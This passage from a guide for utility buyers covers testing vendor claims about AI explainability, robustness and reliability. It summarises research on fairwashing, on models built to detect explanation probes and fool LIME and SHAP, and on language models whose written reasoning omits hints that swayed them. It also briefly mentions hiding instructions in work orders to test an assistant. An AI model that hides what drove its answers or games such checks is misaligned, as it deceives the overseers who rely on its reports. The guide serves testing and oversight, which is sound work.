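The two numbers add up to the full rise from 10 to 80, but you can't tell from either one that the two gases are much more alarming together than apart. With 30 readings there are over a billion combinations, so the software has to take shortcuts. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that SHAP is provably right when inputs act separately, but averages over too much to be meaningful when many of them interact.

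These tools also depend on strict assumptions about the data that rarely hold, according to *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff. For example, a faulty transformer often produces several gases at once, but the tools may change the level of one gas and leave the others alone. The model then scores a combination of gas levels that is very unlikely to occur in a real transformer.

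Image models often come with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to the model's output. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A utility might see such a map next to a drone photo of a cracked insulator.

A language model can write out its reasoning in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other text.

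### How researchers learned to distrust them

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they ran two tests on image models. In one, they replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so the model could memorize its training set but only guess on new images. A real explanation should change a great deal in both cases.

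Two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the model the researchers scrambled. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. For some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after scrambling, even though a numerical comparison showed the map had changed. Buyers who repeat the test should therefore compare the maps numerically as well as by eye.

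The next experiments were about deliberate deception. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) defined the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They imagined a company whose customers sue over unfair decisions and demand an explanation. Their program, LaundryML, searches for a short list of readable rules that mostly agrees with the company's model but looks fairer.

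The researchers tested LaundryML on a model that uses census data to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The share the model rated as high earners differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. Gender was the second most important input in the model and the least important in the rule list. The program could also produce a separate explanation for each woman the model had rated as a low earner, with no gender gap among people similar to her. It was less successful on criminal records, where the best rule list agreed with the model on only 74.8 percent of people.

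Slack and colleagues showed that a vendor can fool LIME and SHAP even if the customer runs them. They built a model that judged 6,172 Florida defendants purely by race. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of records, and these copies look unlike real records. The researchers therefore added a detector that recognized the copies and sent them to a harmless second model. When the second model used a single meaningless input, LIME ranked that input first for every defendant tested, and SHAP did so for 84 percent. Real defendants still got the racist decisions, although the version built to fool SHAP gave a different decision from the original model in 9 percent of cases.

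Anders, Pasliev and colleagues proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that for any classifier, someone can build another that behaves identically on the data but has any explanation maps the builder chooses. They also proposed changes that make explanation methods harder to manipulate.

It isn't clear who first used the term "explainability-washing". "Fairwashing" is a related term from 2019, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* mentions "mathwashing", or trusting machines because they work with numbers. Explainability-washing is broader than fairwashing because it covers any property a buyer cares about. For example, a failure predictor could rely on which depot maintains a transformer while its screen shows only gas readings.

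### Explanations as a selling point

Vendors have a commercial reason to offer explanations. Birand runs Fero Labs, which sells explainable AI to manufacturers. In *Drive smarter decision making with explainable machine learning*, he contrasted "black box AI" with explainable machine learning, which he called a crucial route to smarter and more efficient decisions. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, design guidance from the business software company SAP, recommends adding SHAP or LIME when the underlying model isn't explainable. It lists this under "Building Trust", though it says it aims for the right level of trust and warns against both too much and too little.

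Neither example proves explainability-washing. That would require evidence that a particular product's explanations fail to match its model, and buyers rarely publish such tests. The Texas, SEC and FTC cases over AI advertising centered on claims other than explainability. *What's Wrong with “Explainable A.I.”*, We Count's summary of a 2022 Fortune article, makes the broader complaint that the explanation methods companies sell are often faulty and misleading.

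Regulation may add to the temptation. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) observe that EU and US policy treats explainability as central to compliance, while even the best methods often give wrong or incomplete explanations. A vendor can satisfy a checklist with a chart that nobody has tested. Different methods also often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, so the vendor may have several charts to choose from. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a company could pick the explanation that hides unfairness or helps it avoid blame. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor to name its method and settings before any test.

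### Whether a language model's written reasons are the real ones

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a remark such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the main results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that such hints swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

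Young then ran 12 downloadable models a total of 41,832 times. The share of influential hints mentioned in their output ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. But the rates also depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

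In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports that in December 2025, 11 leading models mentioned the hint 20.7 percent of the time. This isn't comparable with Young's figures, because Mehta counted every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored it. A model that ignores a hint has less reason to mention it.

Mehta also tried ordering the models to report any hints. The models then mentioned every hint, but their accuracy fell by 15.9 points, and they appeared to report hints in 68.2 percent of questions that had none. That last figure may be too high, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also occur in "I notice no hints". Even so, a vendor can't assume that adding "explain honestly" to the prompt solves the problem.

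The vendor's choice of what to display also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8 percent, it mentioned the hint in neither. If a product shows only the final answer, the buyer should ask to see the preliminary reasoning as well.

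Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models reaching answers through illogical shortcuts that they did not acknowledge. People confirmed 13 such cases from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the same model graded that reasoning in a separate session, it marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13.

Reading a model's reasoning closely doesn't reveal which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish it many times, and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both began with "Alternatively, maybe" and looked equally important. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that read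 the text were much worse than this experiment at picking out the important steps.

There is still a good case for keeping written reasoning. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that it can be very useful for monitoring even if it doesn't match the model's computation exactly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An engineer who sees in the reasoning that a model has confused two pumps has found an error, even if the reasoning is incomplete. But the evidence counts against treating the reasoning as complete, or as proof that nothing else influenced the answer.

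A buyer can run the hint experiment on its own records. Suppose a power company takes 100 past turbine faults unrelated to the cooling fan. It adds "The shift supervisor suspects the cooling fan" to each log and asks the product for a diagnosis. It then repeats the test with a neutral sentence, "The shift supervisor has signed the log". The comparison is necessary because disrupting the format alone can change what a model does, as *Why2Speak* (2026) found when testing a model's reasoning.

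If the product diagnoses a fan fault in 24 cases with the first sentence and 2 with the second, the supervisor's suspicion probably changed about 22 diagnoses. If that suspicion appears in the reasoning for only 9 of the 24, the reasoning isn't a faithful account of what drove the diagnosis. The company should also test correct hints. In a study of DeepSeek-R1 that Young describes, the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

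### Four tests on a transformer-failure predictor

Now suppose an electricity company is testing a predictive model that uses gas readings, oil temperature, load, age and the number of oil samples engineers took in the past year. The model gives one transformer a risk of 82 percent, and the vendor's screen lists acetylene as the main reason, followed by ethylene. The company can run the first three tests with black-box access if it can submit edited records, but the fourth requires access to the model itself.

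**Change the input that the explanation names.** The company resets one reading at a time to its value from a year earlier, when the transformer was healthy, and has the model score the record again. These invented results show what it might find:

| Reading reset to its earlier value | Risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Acetylene | 76% |
| Ethylene | 74% |
| Acetylene and ethylene together | 58% |
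| Oil temperature | 80% |
| Number of oil samples | 31% |

The number of samples affects the model's output far more than the gases do. Engineers take extra samples when they are already worried about a transformer, so the output largely reflects their existing suspicions. That would make the model much less useful for finding faults that nobody has noticed, and users can't tell this from the screen.

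The company then repeats the test on 100 alerts. The vendor may have agreed that, in at least 90 of them, resetting the top-ranked reading would lower the score more than resetting any other reading. If that happens in only 37, the claim is false.

If either gas alone is enough to trigger the alert, resetting just one will change nothing even though both matter, so the company should also reset readings in pairs. Resetting readings can also create physically unlikely records. Arcing inside a transformer produces both acetylene and hydrogen, so a record with high acetylene and normal hydrogen may get a meaningless score. Where possible, the company should check the result against real transformers that differ mainly in one reading.

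**A buyer can repeat the explanation on nearly identical inputs.** The company makes 50 copies of the record and shifts each gas reading slightly, within the laboratory's margin of error. The predicted risk stays between 80 and 84 percent, but the screen lists acetylene as the main reason in 29 copies and ethylene in 21, which is close to a coin toss. If the risk had also varied widely, a changing explanation might have been correct. The company should also rerun the explanation on the unaltered record, because LIME generates random variations of the record and can give a different answer each time. An explanation that stays the same across these tests may still be wrong.

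**Comparing two methods.** LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the company can run SHAP itself. Suppose SHAP ranks the number of oil samples first in 71 of the 100 alerts, while the vendor's screen never shows it. Communications of the ACM reports that leading methods regularly disagree, and that most users can't resolve the disagreement and may choose the explanation that fits what they already believe. Here the first test resolves it in favor of SHAP.

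Two explanation methods that agree may share a weakness, but using a second method still makes deception harder. For example, the models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

In a **scrambling test**, the company watches the vendor replace the model's parameters with random numbers or retrain it on shuffled records of which transformers failed. The company then compares the old and new rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two are unrelated. A result of 0.95 would mean that the ranking hardly depends on the model.

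The vendor's engineers might then discover that their screen ranks gases by how far each exceeds a standard limit. That is a sensible engineering rule, and it may be why the explanations looked convincing, but it has nothing to do with how the model calculates risk. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the explanations were right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

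The first test also works on language models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used it to investigate why Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

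Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. With any of these tools, an AI agent was no better at predicting which edits to the input would change the model's behavior than it was from reading the transcript alone. The same kinds of tool had worked in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden behavior into the model. A buyer who gets access to a model's internals should therefore still edit the input and check whether the behavior changes. This experiment cost Karvonen and colleagues about one or two dollars per investigation.

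### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person reading it. *The State of AI Ethics Report* notes that people tend to trust a system too much when it explains itself. In a study with domain experts, Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) showed that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a flawed model, even when the explanations closely match its outputs.

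Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* that developers struggle to design explanations that users can understand. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate them and then discard them.

None of this work measured decisions in a control room, so a utility should make its own comparison. It could give engineers 40 past alerts, including 15 false ones, and show each engineer the explanations for a different half of the alerts. The utility should then count how often engineers accept true and false alerts with and without explanations. If explanations make them accept more of both, the explanations have increased their trust without improving their judgment.

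### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organizations should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read directly. A separate explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, but one that doesn't is wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Slack and colleagues summarize Rudin as also arguing that such explanations may show correlations rather than the original computation.

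For the transformer, an interpretable model might be a short list of rules: if acetylene has doubled in a month, the risk is high; otherwise, if ethylene is above its limit and the load is heavy, the risk is medium; otherwise, it is low. An engineer can follow every decision and object to any rule that makes no physical sense, such as one based on the number of oil samples.

Rudin argues, contrary to the usual view, that simple models are no less accurate than complex ones on tables of meaningful measurements, which make up much of a utility's data. For photographs and language, however, no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a large model. A utility that has already bought a complex product may only be able to get an imperfect explanation. That explanation can still help engineers find a possible error, which they can confirm by changing the input.

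CISA and its partners call it "an open question" whether explanation tools are adequate for OT, and they advise operators to explore interpretable models where possible. A buyer can ask the vendor to train one on the same data and compare its accuracy with the complex model's. If the complex model catches 84 of 100 past failures and the interpretable one catches 81 with no more false alarms, the difference could easily be chance, and the interpretable model is probably the better purchase. If the interpretable model catches only 60, the buyer has to weigh the additional missed failures against the difficulty of checking the complex model.

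The buyer also has to confirm that the readable model is the one making the decisions. In the fairwashing experiment, LaundryML built readable rule lists with an algorithm that Rudin had helped develop, but a different model had made the decisions. The electricity company can apply the rules to its past records, by hand or in a spreadsheet, and compare the results with the product's. If the rules are the model, every result will match.

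## Testing a claim that the system is robust

A product can be repeatable, well documented and honestly explained, and still fail the first time a sensor breaks. The inputs that test robustness come in four main kinds, and a product that copes with one kind may do badly with another:

| Kind | Example at a water company | What a vendor's figure tends to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensors | A flow meter slowly drifts | Missing readings or small random errors |
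| Conditions absent from the training data | The hottest summer on record | Usually nothing |
| Harmless rewording | "Shut off" instead of "isolate" | One wording, tried once |
| Deliberate attack | Someone alters readings to hide a burst main | A fixed list of known attacks |

An ordinary accuracy figure usually covers none of the four kinds of robustness, because the vendor measured it on records much like those the model learned from. Research has a similar gap. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of image problems whose makers note that researchers study artificial disturbances more often than real changes in conditions. A buyer should therefore ask which kind a figure covers and test the others itself.

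Suppose a water company is considering two products. One is a predictive model that forecasts daily demand and detects burst mains from flow and pressure readings. The other is a language-model assistant that answers questions from control-room staff. The company sets a pass mark for each test before seeing any results.

### Faulty sensors

The company takes last year's data, damages one sensor's readings at a time and has the installed model repeat its forecasts. On clean data the average error is 5.0 percent. To pass, the model must stay at or below 6.0 percent whichever sensor fails. These invented results are for the worst sensor in each case:

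| Fault | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Missing readings | 5.3% |
| Brief spikes to ten times the true flow | 5.5% |
| Stuck at the last value | 5.8% |
| Drifting by 1 percent a week | 7.4% |

Sensor drift causes the model to fail. Software can easily detect a missing reading and fill in an estimate, but a slow drift looks like a real rise in demand. A vendor that had tested its product only with missing readings could truthfully report that it tolerates sensor faults.

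The company should look at each sensor separately. If one sensor's failure doubles the error and the other 19 make no difference, the average error rises by only 5 percent. It should also disable all the sensors at one site together, since a power cut can do that. A second pass mark could cover whether the product alerts staff to the faulty sensor, since an alert makes a worse forecast less dangerous.

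### Conditions absent from the training data

Vendors often set aside a random tenth of their records for testing. If a heat wave lasted ten days, about nine of those days will be in the training data, so the remaining day is hardly new to the model. The buyer should test on a whole period that the model has never seen. It can use months after the training data ends, or have the vendor retrain the model without data from the hottest summer and then forecast that summer. Retraining tests the vendor's method, not the exact model on sale.

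The buyer might set the pass mark at an average error of no more than 7.5 percent on the 20 hottest days, one and a half times the normal 5 percent. Those days may all fall in one heat wave, in which case passing shows only how the system handled that event. A hydraulic simulator lets the buyer test other events, such as a burst main during a freeze, but the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Conditions will keep changing after purchase, so the contract has to provide for later checks.

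A system's performance can fall sharply even when its task stays the same. Ladner and colleagues' competition included a network trained to recognize German traffic signs. It classified 96 percent of German test photos correctly, but only 88 percent of Belgian ones and 82 percent of Chinese ones, even though its makers had limited the foreign photos to types of sign that also occur in Germany. Its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times its rate on German ones. A leak detector trained on another country's pipes could have the same problem.

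### Harmless rewording and Humanity's First Exam

An assistant that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when someone phrases it differently. The best recent evidence on this inconsistency comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each group has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, so the exam tests more than rewording.

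The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations, they averaged 86 percent. Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. If a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time.

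A vendor may quote a leading model's results but run its product on a smaller one to save money, and cheaper models can do far worse. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest consistency score was 18.6 percent, although all 12 scored at least 98.5 percent when one success in several tries was enough.

These figures are not general error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the most common mistakes were misjudging position or direction and miscounting objects. These errors matter more for a product that reads gauges or drone photos than for one that handles only text.

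The water company can build a similar test from its own work. It writes 100 questions with known answers, such as which valve isolates a particular main, and words each in four ways, including abbreviations and typing errors typical of its staff. To pass, the assistant must answer at least 95 of the 100 questions correctly in all four wordings.

Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions, each in four wordings, and gets 388 of the 400 answers right, or 97 percent. If the 12 errors fall on 11 different questions, it has answered only 89 questions correctly in every wording, so it fails. An engineer should confirm beforehand that the four wordings mean the same thing. The company should also add some questions where a small change, such as "open" to "close", does alter the meaning, because an assistant that ignored such words would otherwise do well.

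### Deliberate attack

Random testing is a poor way to predict how a product will cope with an attacker. If one combination of false readings in 10,000 hides a burst main, random tests may never find it, but an attacker can search for it. The company therefore has to specify the attacker it is testing against as well as the input.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft from NIST, provides a vocabulary for testing a robustness claim. Apostol Vassilev of NIST and four colleagues classify attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the product's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacks include evasion, in which the attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong, and data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. NIST (2026) says this edition focuses on attacks on AI agents and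 is meant to establish a common language for future standards. The agency published the draft on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December, so a specification that uses its terms should cite the draft by date.

For the burst detector, the company could write:

| Heading | Specification |
|---|---|
| Stage | The product is in service |
| Goal | To stop the product from reporting a burst |
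| Capabilities | Can change any two of 16 pressure readings by up to 0.5 bar |
| Knowledge | Has the manual and a trial account, but not the model's parameters |
| Pass mark | The product still reports at least 27 of 30 past bursts within an hour |

Testers should work on an isolated copy of the system. To test the assistant, they could hide instructions in 50 work orders and pass it only if it obeys none of them. If all 50 attempts fail, the 3/*n* rule suggests that attacks of the same kind succeed less than 6 percent of the time, but this limit doesn't apply to new kinds of attack.

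Published defenses have often failed once testers adapted their attacks to them. If a vendor says its product blocked 99 percent of 10,000 attacks, the buyer should ask whether the testers knew how the defense worked and could change their methods after each failure. If the testers ran a list of older attacks instead, 99 percent is the best the buyer can expect against attackers who adapt.

### From surviving attacks to a guarantee

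Testers who find no input that makes a product fail may have missed one. A mathematical guarantee is stronger because it covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody tried.

Grid operators solve a problem called optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce, and neural networks can predict the solution. A team from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted nine such networks and 69 problems to VNN-COMP, an annual competition for software that verifies neural networks. For each problem, the software had to determine whether a network's prediction could break a physical limit by more than a set tolerance if demand on the grid varied within a set range. The limits applied to power balance, line capacity, generator output and voltage.

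The team chose the ranges and tolerances so that a simple attack program would not easily find a violation. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, found violations in six of the 69 problems, proved that none was possible in 62, and could not decide the last one. Another entrant, SuperSimple, could find violations only with a standard attack and found none, so a vendor relying on that attack could have reported no violations in any of the 69 problems.

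The team set the difficulty of the problems, so six in 69 is not a failure rate for grid software. The team also notes that its changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

### How formal verification works

Tools such as α,β-CROWN perform formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a precise specification. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. For a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of unsafe outputs *S*, the tool tries to prove that

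*f*(*x*) is not in *S*, for every *x* in *X*.

For the burst detector, a tool would work roughly like this:

1. Take a past burst and let *X* be every set of pressures within 0.05 bar of the recorded ones. Let *S* be the answer "no burst".
2. Calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can reach. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 1.0 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.5 and 0.6, its result must lie between 1.4 and 1.7.
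3. Carry these bounds through to the output. If they rule out "no burst", the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, split the problem into smaller parts and repeat. The bounds may have been too wide, because they can include combinations of values that never occur together.
5. Stop after proving every part, finding an input that gives "no burst", or running out of time.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Most tools for large networks therefore sometimes return no answer.

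### What verification could handle in 2026

Four sets of problems from the 2026 competition show the range. The results are α,β-CROWN's:

| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a solution to optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify reworded sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
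| Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks are the closest to a pump-failure predictor, because they estimate a part's remaining life from a series of sensor readings. Some problems allowed 2 to 16 readings to be wrong by 5 to 40 percent. Others required checking whether the estimate moved in the right direction when readings changed, or stayed in the expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, so a buyer could reasonably ask for this kind of proof for a small predictive model.

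The sentence results may understate how robust the network is. For each sentence, the makers turned its rewordings into lists of numbers and drew a box around them. A tool refutes the robustness claim if it finds any point in the box that the network misclassifies, but that point may not correspond to a real sentence.

The photograph network, with 138 million parameters, was the largest in the competition, but size is only part of the difficulty. In the developers' tests for another set of problems, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, even though the image networks were much smaller and had been trained to be provably robust. Such training also reduces accuracy. One of these networks classified 57 percent of images correctly, and the tool could prove only 35 percent both correct and safe from small changes.

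Proofs of robustness remain far out of reach for large language models. Qwen3-235B, the open model in the Feynman experiment, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the photograph network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proved properties of some internal calculations in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but it proved nothing about the model's answers.

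It is also hard to define a range that covers text inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a tool that can only send inputs and see outputs may have to try them all. A safety envelope is usually a more practical way to get a guarantee for a product built on a large model.

The verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave 94. A buyer should ask for proofs from two independent tools and test any reported failure on the product itself. The buyer should also check that the proofs cover the version on sale and not, for example, the model before quantization, since even ordinary rounding can change a result very close to the limit.

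### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for larger classifiers, because it needs only their outputs. To classify one set of readings, the product makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the original readings can change before that answer could change. The distance is

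*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The symbols mean:

- *R* is the radius of the guarantee. The answer stays the same if the total change to the input is smaller than *R*.
- σ is the standard deviation of the added noise.
- *p*A is the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy.
- *p*B is the probability that it gives the second most common one.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with a probability of 90 percent.

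Suppose the burst detector uses noise with σ = 0.25 bar and answers "burst" on 90 percent of noisy copies and "no burst" on 10 percent. Then

*R* = 0.125 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.32 bar.

The product can only estimate the two probabilities from a sample, so it has to use cautious values. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample give "burst", the 3/*n* rule supports a *p*A of only about 0.997, which gives a radius of 0.69 bar with 95 percent confidence.

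The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual readings. A radius of 0.32 bar allows for one pressure sensor being wrong by just under 0.32 bar, or for all 16 being wrong by just under 0.08 bar each. If the sensors are accurate to within 0.05 bar, their combined error can't exceed 0.2 bar, so the guarantee covers normal measurement error. But it doesn't cover a failed sensor that reads zero when the true pressure is 4 bar, because that change is more than 12 times the radius.

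Cohen and colleagues' classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was provably correct on 49 percent of test images under any change smaller than 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a change of 0.5 on their scale is enough to shift one color value in one pixel by half its range, or every value in the image by about a third of one brightness step.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says the main weakness of randomized smoothing is the time it takes. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed version, so the product has to process all those noisy copies for every decision in service. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that smoothing also tends to reduce accuracy. For example, noise of 0.25 bar may hide a small burst that lowers the pressure by only 0.1 bar.

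The usual form of smoothing also treats all inputs alike. That is reasonable for 16 identical pressure sensors, but if the model also uses temperature, the company has to decide how many degrees count as much as one bar. Researchers have developed versions that allow different margins for different inputs. Every version guarantees only that the answer won't change, so if the detector misses a burst, smoothing may guarantee that it would also miss the burst with slightly different readings.

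## Running an acceptance trial on the operator's own system

An acceptance trial runs the whole product on the operator's own data and equipment before anyone relies on it, whereas tests of a single property use inputs the buyer chose for the purpose. A careful trial has four stages: replaying historical data, connecting the product to real controllers on a test bench, running it in shadow mode (on live data, with nobody acting on its outputs), and using it live on a small part of the system.

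The joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends the same general order. It advises operators to start on infrastructure built for testing, where they can repeat simple simulations quickly, and then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. The AI should go into production only after that, for further testing.

### The generator example

The guidance works through a fictional case in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. Its targets are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a machine runs. Data collection must not push network use above 80 percent of bandwidth, and false alarms must be "rare".

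A buyer would have to make these goals more specific before testing them. "Rare" needs a number. The only risk in the example is replacing equipment too early, although missing a failure could cost far more. The 30-day minimum also needs an upper limit, because a tool whose alarm was always on would "predict" every failure. The company could count only alarms that came between 30 and 90 days before the failure.

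Suppose a company with 40 generators adopts the example's goals. It might set these conditions, with invented numbers:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of five past years | Failures caught, failures missed and false alarms | The tool would have cut downtime by at least 25 percent | Its scores depend on data from after the date of the score |
| Test bench, two weeks | Effects on controllers and the network | Network load stays within 80 percent and the controllers keep their normal timing | The tool sends a controller any command |
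| Shadow mode, six months | Gaps in live data, and false alarms under present conditions | It raises six false alarms or fewer | It raises seven or more |
| Live use on four generators, one year | What staff do with an alarm and what they find when they inspect | Inspections confirm at least half of the alarms | The usual checks find serious damage that the tool missed |

As with any pass mark, the company should write these conditions down before it starts.

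### How data leakage spoils a replay

A replay is the cheapest stage, and the only one that can cover years of failures in a few days. But data leakage can easily spoil it. This happens when the test data contains information the tool would not have had at the time. The tool can then score very well on past failures and do badly on future ones.

The most obvious leak is a test record that was also in the training data, but plant records can contain less obvious leaks. When a sensor drops out for an hour, the data historian may fill the gap by interpolating between the readings before and after it, so the filled-in values partly depend on later readings. A technician may enter a fault code a week after a breakdown but date it to the first symptom.

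The company can test directly for leaks of future data into the tool's scores. For each of 50 dates in the replay, it deletes everything recorded after that date and has the tool score the generators again. If a score for 3 March changes when the later data is removed, the tool was using that data. For this to work, the company needs the records as they stood on each date, without later corrections.

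Some information is available at the time but still makes the tool look better than it is. The count of oil samples did this in the transformer example, and an extra vibration sensor could do the same here if technicians fitted it because they suspected a faulty bearing.

### Running the replay as a blind trial

In a blind trial, the vendor doesn't know the answers. The company could run one like this:

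1. **Split the history by date.** Give the vendor the first three years of an eight-year record, with the failures marked, so that it can tune the tool. Hold back the last five.
2. **Hide the outcomes.** Remove serial numbers and any log entries that reveal a failure. Include all 40 generators, because a vendor that receives only the ones that failed knows to raise an alarm on each.
3. **Freeze the tool.** The vendor fixes the version and alarm settings, then hands over a dated list of every alarm before it sees any results.
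4. **Judge the failures separately.** An engineer who hasn't seen the alarms decides which events count as failures and when each one happened.
5. **Compare once.** If the vendor adjusts the tool and tries again on the same records, the second result is no longer blind, because the vendor now knows where the tool went wrong.

A vendor that also services the generators may remember the failures. In that case, the company should run the frozen tool itself.

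The company should also run its existing vibration alarms on the same five years of data, since the guidance advises operators to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs. If the old alarms would have caught 17 of the same failures equally early, the company would be paying for very little improvement.

### What 18 catches out of 20 can prove

Suppose the five years contain 20 failures and the tool catches 18, or 90 percent. With so few failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68 to 99 percent. A tool that catches only 68 percent of failures in the long run would catch 18 or more out of 20 in about one trial in 40.

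A high detection rate does not guarantee the 25 percent cut in downtime either. If each unplanned failure stops a generator for 100 hours and a planned repair takes 60, the 20 failures caused 2,000 hours of downtime, and 18 timely warnings would have prevented 18 × 40 = 720 of them, or 36 percent. But if the tool also raised 50 false alarms, and each would have taken a generator out of service for eight hours, they would have added 400 hours. The net reduction is 320 hours, or 16 percent, so the tool fails the trial.

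To reach the target, the tool could raise no more than 27 false alarms in the five years. Even with 27, the saving would be only about 16 percent if the tool's true detection rate is 68 percent. The company therefore has to decide whether to buy if only the central estimate meets the target, or to require that the lower end of the interval meet it too.

Comparing downtime before and after the purchase would not quickly show whether the tool helps. The company has about four failures a year. Even if the tool did nothing, the company would have three or fewer in about 43 percent of years by chance, and a salesperson could present that as an improvement of at least 25 percent.

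A small utility is in a much harder position. If it has had only two failures and the tool catches both, the interval runs from about 16 to 100 percent, which says almost nothing. It can still do several things:

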